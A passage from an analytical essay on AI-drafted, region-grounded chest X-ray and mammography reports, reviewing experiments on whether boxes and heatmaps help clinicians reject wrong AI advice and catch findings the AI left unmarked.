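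The reply also fails for shortcuts, where a model relies on something that merely accompanies a disease. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax could correctly describe 50 patients who have both, and box the right part of the lung each time. Every check would succeed, and the radiologist would have good reason to think that the model recognises a pneumothorax. But the model would miss the condition in a patient who had no drain yet, and who most needed the diagnosis. If it had boxed the drains instead, the radiologist would have had reason to suspect the shortcut.

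A hospital can measure a system's accuracy without knowing what the model relied on. If 98% of the system's sentences have been right, that is a good basis for trusting the next one, as long as the patients stay similar. Average accuracy can still hide poor accuracy in patients without drains, and a shortcut can stop working with a new scanner or on a different ward. Hospitals could look for these failures by testing such groups separately, but they would first have to suspect the shortcut.

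A model can give consistent answers without relying on the image. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found that rewording a question changed MedGemma-27B's answer in 9.4% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But the larger model also gave the same answer 85.0% of the time when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one.

The reply is weakest for sentences without boxes. A reader who has confirmed several boxed findings may conclude that the model examines the image carefully, and therefore trust "no pneumothorax" in the same report. Good boxes would support that conclusion only if they showed that the model bases its statements on the image. Even then, the model might not handle negative statements the same way as positive ones.

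The image-use audit replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. With these images, whenever the three multimodal models that normally used the image answered a question about a finding, they answered "no". Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, and the other two may have recognised that the picture wasn't an X-ray. But "no" seems to be the models' default when they detect nothing, so a negative statement is weak evidence that the model searched the lungs.

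How much the model relies on the image may also depend on a sentence's position in the report. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and Subramanian (2026) that compared real images with blank ones while giving the model more and more of the preceding report. The advantage of the real image shrank as the text grew, which suggests that later sentences depend more on the earlier text. If so, finding that the first sentence is well grounded in the image is weak evidence that later ones are.

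Where normal findings are common, a system can score well on whole reports by writing sentences that report no abnormality and aren't based on the image, so these scores don't establish whether the box shows what the model relied on. Seibold and colleagues tested a fixed report that described every patient as normal. On OpenI, a public collection of chest X-rays, the fixed report scored 0.615 on the GREEN measure and RGRG scored 0.614. On another collection, MIMIC-CXR, RGRG did better, scoring 0.272 against 0.160 for the fixed report.

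## Do marked regions help clinicians reject wrong AI advice?

Marked regions make clinicians more likely to accept correct AI advice, but it is much less clear that they help clinicians reject wrong advice. Of five experiments that compared readers' responses to wrong advice, three found no clear benefit from marks. The other two had more favourable results, but they always showed the marks last, after readers had seen the same images with unmarked advice.

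In all of these experiments, the AI gave a diagnosis, a score or a verdict such as "abnormal", with a box or heatmap beside it, rather than a grounded report.

### How readily clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review's clearest estimate of the problem comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

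| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Screenshots published by Medical Xpress (2023) show that the software could display its results as a heatmap, which readers could turn off. Having a heatmap available didn't prevent automation bias, but these figures don't separate readings with the heatmap from readings without it, so they can't show whether it reduced the bias.

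Wrong advice can also lead radiologists to give wrong answers on X-rays they would otherwise have read correctly. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image. The researchers presented these labels as the output of an AI program but had chosen them themselves, making them wrong for four X-rays with cancer and eight without. One radiologist didn't fully believe that the labels came from an AI, so the analysis included only the other five.

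Without advice, the radiologists failed to request a scan in 2.7% of their readings of the four X-rays with cancer. That rose to 33.0% when the supposed AI called those X-rays normal. On the eight X-rays without cancer, unnecessary requests rose from 51.4% of readings without advice to 86.0% when the supposed AI called them abnormal.

Those figures come from a session in which the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. When they believed it would be deleted, they missed 26.7% of the four cancers and requested 80.5% of the unnecessary scans. Only the fall in unnecessary scans was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is on record. If so, some errors came from caution about liability, which a box would do little to reduce.

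### When the advice is right

A team led from Johns Hopkins University tested boxes on 220 US physicians in 2022. The group included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of all the physicians were residents. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from a fictional AI assistant called ChestAId. They read a short patient history and opened the X-ray, then saw the AI's advice, which they could accept, edit or discard. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

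The physicians saw one of two kinds of explanation, chosen at random. One was a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other was an X-ray of a typical case of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray. Three expert radiologists prepared both kinds by hand.

When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown example images. They also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds rather than 23. The largest gain was on a rib fracture, where accuracy rose from 46% to 64%. That fits the idea that boxes help most with findings that are hard to locate but easy to judge.

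Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared the same advice with and without marks on the image. They gave 223 physicians in the US and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a diagnosis, and added arrows to half of them. Some physicians believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The analysis excluded two X-rays, one because it was normal and had nothing to mark, and the other because of a technical fault.

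Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine physicians and by 3.41 points among radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant.

All of the advice in this experiment was correct, and a diagnosis counted as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. A physician who accepted everything without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or just made the advice more convincing. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice because one or two wrong answers among just eight cases might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser altogether. They expected that their participants would also have followed wrong advice, as physicians in their previous experiment often had.

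Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, used a real AI system that made its own mistakes. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, and seven of the X-rays did. All of the radiologists saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

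The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of how often readers were right on X-rays with a lesion and how often they were right on X-rays without one. Radiologists with heatmaps reached 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the score. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% compared with 72.4%).

Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. The published averages imply that radiologists cleared about 77% of these X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without. The heatmaps therefore mainly prevented the radiologists' own false alarms. A radiologist unsure about a faint shadow may have been reassured when the heatmap showed nothing suspicious there, or may have found the AI's score more believable.

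### When the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment designed to study faulty AI advice. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

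Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

The table compares this result with three of the experiments already described. To make them roughly comparable, it gives the share of right answers when the advice was wrong or biased.

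| Task | Mark | Compared with | Right answers without the mark | Right answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray diagnosis (ChestAId) | Box | Example X-ray | 26.1% | 23.6% |
| Finding lung lesions | Heatmap | AI score only | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Causes of respiratory failure | Heatmap | AI prediction only | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Follow-up CT, X-rays without cancer | Box | AI verdict only | 14.0% | 19.5% |

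The levels in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks varied in difficulty and in how much a reader had to do to be right. Readers did better with the marks in two comparisons and worse in two. The ChestAId, respiratory failure and CT comparisons were too uncertain to count as evidence of an effect.

#### Boxes around the wrong diagnosis

The ChestAId experiment comes closest to testing a box beside a false statement, but it had little data on wrong advice. Physicians made 191 diagnoses with wrong advice and a box, and 238 with wrong advice and an example image. If each diagnosis is treated as independent, the results are compatible with anything from boxes lowering accuracy by about 11 percentage points to raising it by about six.

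The results for individual X-rays don't show a consistent pattern either:

| Correct diagnosis | AI's wrong advice | Correct with example image | Correct with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pneumonia in the lingula | 39% | 21% |
| Dislocated joint at the collarbone | Pleural plaque | 30% | 13% |
| Hiatus hernia | Normal | 20% | 22% |
| Right pneumothorax | Right lower lobe pneumonia | 26% | 27% |
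| Right upper lobe pneumonia | Congested lung veins | 58% | 48% |
| Rib fracture | Lung nodule | 6.5% | 22% |
| Pulmonary edema | Left lower lobe pneumonia | 20% | 17% |
| Left pneumothorax | Left lower lobe pneumonia | 18% | 21% |

Physicians did better with boxes than with example images on four X-rays and worse on the other four. Each percentage is based on only 19 to 39 diagnoses, so the difference on any one X-ray means little. The case in the first row is the most like a false finding in a draft report, because the AI diagnosed pneumonia on a normal X-ray. In that case, six of 28 physicians gave the right answer with a box, compared with 11 of 28 with an example image.

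In the other rows, physicians had to reject the advice and also find the correct diagnosis. A physician who correctly dismissed the nodule but missed the broken rib scored zero. A clinician checking a draft report can remove a false sentence without finding the true diagnosis, so 23.6% probably understates how often physicians could reject a false finding.

The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation and no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than either. An example image of pneumonia might make a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia more convincing. If so, a box that did as badly as the example image could also be worse than plain advice.

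The Johns Hopkins team also measured "simple trust", which they describe as relying on the advice without verifying it. They divided how far a physician's diagnosis moved towards or away from the advice by the seconds the physician spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick disagreement gives a strongly negative one, and a slow decision of either kind gives a score near zero.

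Physicians with boxes scored higher on simple trust than those with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. The team took this as a warning that boxes could increase overreliance. But the measure doesn't distinguish careless decisions from efficient checks. A physician who looks inside a box, recognises a fracture and agrees within five seconds gets the same score as one who agrees without looking. Efficient checking is a less convincing explanation when the advice was wrong, because faster agreement then brought no gain in accuracy. Still, physicians with boxes weren't clearly more likely to be wrong, and mostly reached the same wrong answers sooner.

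However, the type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A hospital that asked its radiologists whether they liked the boxes could easily miss a change in how they used them.

#### Heatmaps and the AI's own mistakes

In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps and 57.7% without them. They still did better overall with heatmaps, because wrong predictions were rare. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays: two missed lesions and three false alarms. Compared with radiologists without heatmaps, those with heatmaps got an average of about four more of the other 45 X-rays right and about 0.3 fewer of those five.

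In the same paper, the heatmaps had a different effect on 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Workers who saw heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those who saw only a score overruled 86.4%. Balanced accuracy was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% with only a score.

Senoner and colleagues write that heatmaps helped experts both follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* relies on that account to argue that such explanations can help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The account fits the results for factory workers, but heatmaps helped radiologists only to follow correct predictions.

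The difference between the two groups is also less certain than the number of decisions suggests. The factory AI's scores imply that it, too, made five mistakes in its 200 images. With so few mistakes in each experiment, the difference could depend on which ones the two systems made.

#### Heatmaps that show a bad reason

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore recovered about two of the 11 points lost, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2.

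In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw bones highlighted rather than lungs had reason to doubt a pneumonia prediction. The results suggest that few clinicians made that connection, or that those who did still did not change their answers.

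Sarah Jabbour told the university that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A reader has to know that the colours show what influenced the model, notice that they are in the wrong place, and decide to give the advice less weight. This weakens the case for faithful marks, since many readers might not realise that the model used a shortcut, even with a box around the chest drain. Radiologists might do better than the clinicians in this experiment, who weren't imaging specialists.

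### When readers saw the marks last

In Bernstein and colleagues' final session, the radiologists saw a box around the suspicious region whenever the AI's verdict was "Abnormal". Their miss rate for the four cancers that the AI had called normal was 20.7%, compared with 33.0% in the equivalent session without boxes. Unnecessary scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. The paper lists a reduction in both kinds of error among its key points, but only the drop in missed cancers was statistically significant.

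The four cancers had no boxes in any session because the AI had called those X-rays normal, so the drop in misses can't have come from radiologists looking inside a box and finding that the advice was wrong. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more able to search the unmarked ones. That would help them notice what the AI had left out. The eight false alarms, which did have boxes, are a better test of whether a reader can use a box to reject a false finding.

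A simpler explanation is that the radiologists may have remembered some images or become more sceptical of the advice, because the session with boxes always came last. By then they were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time and had already used supposed AI programs in two sessions. The researchers put the boxes last because a box could have revealed the location of a cancer for later sessions. With five radiologists and four cancers, each session produced only 20 readings of this kind, so a fall of 12 percentage points amounts to two or three readings.

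The most favourable result for marks comes from *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026), which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes in detail. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations up or down by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

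In half of the altered cases, radiologists saw the AI's advice before making a decision. If they then followed the wrong recommendation, the researchers counted it as automation bias. In the other half, radiologists gave an opinion before seeing the advice. If they then gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, the researchers called it anchoring bias.

| Wrong recommendation | AI advice only | AI advice and heatmap |
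|---|---|---|
| Shown before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Shown after the radiologist's decision | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The rates of automation bias and anchoring bias both fell by about half with heatmaps. After statistical adjustment, heatmaps were associated with 44% lower odds of automation bias and 39% lower odds of anchoring bias. The raw counts alone would give a larger reduction in odds, about 60% for each.

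The order of the sessions makes it hard to credit the heatmaps with all of this. By the time the heatmaps appeared, every radiologist had read each mammogram twice and had spent a whole session with an AI that was wrong on at least 30% of cases. Radiologists who noticed that would naturally have trusted the next session's advice less, with or without heatmaps. A month's gap makes particular mammograms harder to remember, but radiologists could easily still remember that the AI was unreliable. The researchers could have separated the two effects by showing half of the radiologists the heatmaps first, or by having another group do a second session without them.

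The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. They changed the AI's recommendation, but the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method. If the heatmaps still reflected the original output, a radiologist could see an alarming category beside a heatmap with no convincing hot spot. When a real system makes a mistake, the same faulty processing usually affects both the category and the heatmap, so they are more likely to agree.

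Some of the counted bias may not have come from the AI's advice. If the AI recommended a wrong category that a radiologist would have chosen anyway, the radiologist was still counted as misled. Radiologists did make mistakes without AI. On the unaltered cases, they were right 86.2% of the time without it and 90.1% of the time with AI and heatmaps. Any such overcounting affects the overall level of bias more than the difference between sessions.

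### Why the results differ

#### Whether the mark contradicts the advice

A marked region is most useful for rejecting advice when what it shows plainly conflicts with the AI's words. Circuit boards may be easier to check this way than X-rays, as Fok and Weld's theory predicts. If a worker can see that a component highlighted by a heatmap is present and correctly fitted, little is left to interpret. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion, a blood vessel or two ribs crossing.

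*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large experiment testing written explanations and heatmaps with clinicians, also found that explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice, with good explanations for right advice and bad ones for wrong advice. Pesapane and colleagues' altered recommendations may have produced this match by accident. In the ChestAId experiment, by contrast, experts drew the boxes to imitate a high-performing system, which gave the wrong advice sensible-looking support.

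Grounded reports may be closer to the ChestAId arrangement, because MAIRA-2 can put a plausible box beside a false sentence. The box can then help the reader spot the error only through the part of the image it marks, not through its position.

#### Experts and non-experts

Experience only partly protects readers from wrong advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' session without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 41.7% of the cases where it came first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. In the session with heatmaps, the rate fell to 20.0% for the least experienced, a larger drop than for the most experienced, who still made a biased decision in about one case in six. Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusual reader could account for much of the pattern.

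The ChestAId team found a related difference in physicians' ratings of the advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while other physicians rated it only 0.39 points more useful. Radiologists were apparently better at sensing when advice was wrong, although many still followed it.

It is harder to tell who benefits most from a mark when the advice is correct. Gaube and colleagues found a significant gain only for non-radiologists, but the radiologists' gain was more than half as large. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they reached 94.6% with AI advice and arrows, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. On the hardest X-ray, arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

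In the ChestAId experiment, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only when the displayed AI confidence score was high, and radiologists did so only when it was low. The team suggests that high-confidence boxes especially swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of example images shown with low confidence. The boxes were also tighter when confidence was high, so the physicians were responding to both the score and the tightness of the boxes.

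This matters for the claim that boxes would make reports easier for clinicians who aren't radiologists to use. These clinicians have the most to gain from being shown where a finding is, but are also less able than radiologists to tell when the marked area doesn't show it.

#### Judging the image first

In the session without heatmaps, wrong advice misled radiologists almost as often when it came after their own decision (33.9%) as when it came before (36.1%). Yet having clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's is a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, and AuntMinnieEurope's account lists it as part of a safer workflow. If anything, the comparison makes this approach look better than it was, because only radiologists who started with the right answer could be counted as abandoning it. The rate among them must therefore have been higher than 33.9%.

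The ChestAId physicians also opened the X-ray before they saw any advice, although they didn't have to commit to a diagnosis. Most of them still gave a wrong answer when the advice was wrong.

Marks may work differently when the reader already has an opinion. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their first reading of a mammogram after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, their main reason was greater trust in the AI. A highlighted region can therefore prompt a reader to look again, but the same output can also reassure a reader who doesn't.

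A radiologist checking a draft report usually sees the AI's text before reading the image. Reading the image first would take up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

#### Persuasive text beside the mark

In a grounded report, the box comes with fluent text, which can itself be persuasive. Jiyoung Song and colleagues tested written rationales without boxes in an August 2026 *Radiology* paper, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 cases from X-rays and other scans with suggestions from a language model. In one arrangement, ChatGPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, the older ChatGPT-4o worked from the images and was right 27% of the time.

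Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers accepted 40% of wrong suggestions with a worse-written rationale, they would accept about 53% with a better-written one. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

One patient's chest wall mass was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, citing the mass's location and how it took up contrast dye. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. For another patient, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and its rationale led all five readers to the right diagnosis after three had started with a wrong one. Both rationales cited features of the scans, so citing real image details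 was evidently not enough to show readers which diagnosis was right.

*Fool Me Once?* likewise found that written explanations caused severe overreliance, but that they could help when clinicians also saw a heatmap. This gives some support for combining text with marked regions. However, the text in that experiment explained the AI's advice, whereas the text in a grounded report is the claim the clinician has to check.

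#### Too few wrong answers

Most of these experiments had enough data to show whether marks help when the advice is right, but not when it is wrong. Researchers want a simulated AI to seem competent, so they make it right most of the time, which leaves few errors for readers to reject. Pesapane and colleagues made the AI wrong more often. This gave them 360 altered readings per session, but it also gave the radiologists more chances to discover that the AI was unreliable.

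Detecting a modest effect would take a much larger experiment. If physicians rejected 25% of wrong advice without boxes and 30% with them, researchers would need roughly 1,250 independent readings of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two cases of wrong advice per physician, as in the ChestAId experiment, that would require about 1,250 physicians in total, nearly six times as many as took part.

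## What happens to findings that have no box?

The boxes mark only what the system has reported. A reader of the invented draft could check both boxes, correctly reject the pneumothorax, accept the consolidation, and still sign a report that misses the nodule behind the heart.

The best evidence on this risk comes from mammography, where software has marked suspicious areas for more than 20 years. In experiments, readers using the software missed more of the cancers it left unmarked than readers who viewed the same images without it. These experiments did not test written reports in which some findings lack boxes.

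### Cancers that the software didn't mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms twice while cameras tracked their eyes. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product from Lunit.

The product outlined every region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the outlines and scores on the image. It covers the version published in *Radiology* in July 2026. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged.

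On the 14 cancers the AI did not detect, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader caught 10 of the 14 alone but five or six with the AI. Familiarity with the images can't easily explain the drop, since it should have improved the second reading.

However, the readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. Median specificity, the share of these women whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Part of the drop in sensitivity could therefore have occurred because readers were recalling fewer women in general in the second round.

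Low scores may have contributed to such a shift. On one normal mammogram, the AI outlined three regions and scored them 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did when they could see the outlines and scores. A reader might take a score of 10 to mean there is little to worry about.

The AI was wrong on nearly half the cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the readers had little experience with it. More experience might not protect them. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

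### The same problem in 2004

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern with older software in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty readers saw 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, along with paper copies showing the software's marks. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had marked only the wrong places in 11 of those cases and nothing in the other nine.

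The readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. They asked 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without marks. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

| Type of case | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
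| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference, 25 points, was on the unmarked cancers. Some of these were probably invisible on the mammogram, but a gap remained (33% versus 54%) after the researchers removed six such cancers from the whole set. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with software also did slightly worse on correctly marked cancers, so they may have been less inclined to recall patients in general. That would explain some of the gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it.

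The gap was about half as large when the software had marked something else on the mammogram. The invented draft resembles those cases because it has two boxes and an unmarked nodule. If the pattern holds for reports, a draft that describes the X-ray as normal and has no boxes is riskier.

The readers weren't good at noticing that the software had got worse. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. Here it missed two-thirds. Of the 10 who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found the marks more useful than in the earlier trial, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

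### Looking less, or dismissing what they see

Alberdi and colleagues suggested two explanations. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or they may see something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. The second habit makes some sense, since most unmarked images in screening are normal, and it may be why readers with the software cleared more of the unmarked normal cases.

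Eye tracking by Taib and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI, down from 0.47 without it. On cases with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Correct AI suggestions didn't change how readers fixated, according to a passage Hall quotes from the study.

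The researchers concluded that readers missed cancers because they searched less. But the number of fixations fell by less than one over a 25-second reading, while sensitivity fell by nearly half, so readers probably also dismissed abnormalities they had seen. The small average drop in fixations could still matter if the missing ones would have landed on the cancer.

Another mammography experiment, led by Gommers, found a clearer shift in attention. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it. With AI, they looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds rather than 4.4, while total reading time hardly changed. This helps when the AI has marked the right place, but it leaves less time for anything the AI has missed.

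Boxes on chest X-rays may have a different effect. In the pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw boxes with the X-ray found the lesion sooner and looked at it for longer, but they also covered more of the lungs and took longer overall. This setup is closer to a grounded report than the mammography experiments are, and the result suggests that boxes needn't narrow a reader's search if the reader has time to spare. A radiologist with a full worklist might search less of the image.

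### Telling clinicians that the AI has no answer

Missing marks may mislead readers only because they look like a finding of "normal". If so, a system could avoid this by showing explicitly when it gives no opinion. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, using cases of acute respiratory failure like those in their earlier heatmap experiment.

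Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For every patient, the AI scored the same three diseases separately. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. For the others, the software replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you", and also replaced a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

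The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was wrong or the filter had selected it for withholding.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatment back to about its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the misleading scores. The claim in the study's title, that withholding increases false negatives, is therefore true only in comparison with no AI.

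Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, despite having confirmed otherwise. The diseases that still had scores may also have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had never used decision-support software, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher when scores were withheld than when there was no AI. Among those who had used it, the rate was two points higher. The researchers didn't test whether the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

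These clinicians were choosing treatments from a patient's record, and they knew which question the AI had left open. A reader of a grounded report gets no such notice about the nodule. If an explicit warning didn't restore clinicians' usual judgment, a general reminder that "the AI may miss findings" probably won't do much either.

### From missing marks to missing sentences

The mammography experiments compared reading with and without software, so they can't isolate the effect of boxes. A plain-text draft would also omit the nodule, so much of the harm could come from using any draft. Boxes would add to that harm only if they lowered the share of omissions that readers catch (*o* in the earlier formula for uncaught errors). Boxes could also raise that share, as Bernstein and colleagues suggested when their radiologists missed fewer unmarked cancers in the session with boxes, although that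 session always came last.

An omission could be harder to catch in a written report than on a mammogram. When mammography software misses a finding, it leaves the area unmarked, but a draft report that misses a nodule may also state that "the lungs are otherwise clear". A reader who half-notices the nodule then sees a written statement that contradicts their impression.

On the other hand, readers of grounded reports might learn that a missing box means little. MAIRA-2's annotators left healed fractures and correctly placed tubes unboxed, so readers would regularly see real features in the image without boxes. Readers of screening software have less reason to discount a missing mark, because the software is meant to mark anything suspicious.

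### Describing every region

One possible remedy is to have the system describe every part of the image. RGRG, for example, could describe all 29 of its anatomical regions instead of selecting a few. The report would then contain a false statement about the missed nodule's location, such as "the area behind the heart is clear", which the reader could check.

The reader would also have many more true statements to check. At three seconds per region, 29 regions would take nearly a minute and a half. The median reading time in the *Radiology* study was already 34 seconds for cases with at least four marks, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. If a model writes "normal" by default when it detects nothing, a box around the area could make an unfounded statement look like the result of a careful search. A short list of places where radiologists often miss findings, such as the tops of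 the lungs and the area behind the heart, would be more practical.

### Reading the image first

If radiologists read the X-ray before seeing the draft, the draft can't affect where they look the first time. The FDA required this order for older mammography software, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). Kunar tested it on 20 students with no medical training, who judged whether mammograms contained a cancer, as one in ten did. In one condition, the students saw any marks together with the image. In the other, they answered first, then saw any marks and answered again.

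Overall, the students missed 21% of the cancers when they answered before seeing the software's marks and 29% when the marks appeared immediately. But answering first made no clear difference for cancers on images with no marks, which are the cases that matter here. It helped when the software had marked the wrong place, but that benefit is doubtful because the students only had to say whether a cancer was present. A student who changed "no" to "yes" because of a misplaced mark got credit for finding a cancer elsewhere in the image.

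Readers may also search the image less carefully at first if they expect the software's marks afterwards. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on the first look when they knew that marks would follow. In a study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers were told to examine the films before looking at the software's marks, and they still did badly on the unmarked cancers.

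Reading first would probably work better if radiologists also wrote down what they saw. If a nodule on that list was missing from the draft, the radiologist would have to deliberately drop it. But writing the list would add to the time that reading first already takes.

### Checking again after the report is signed

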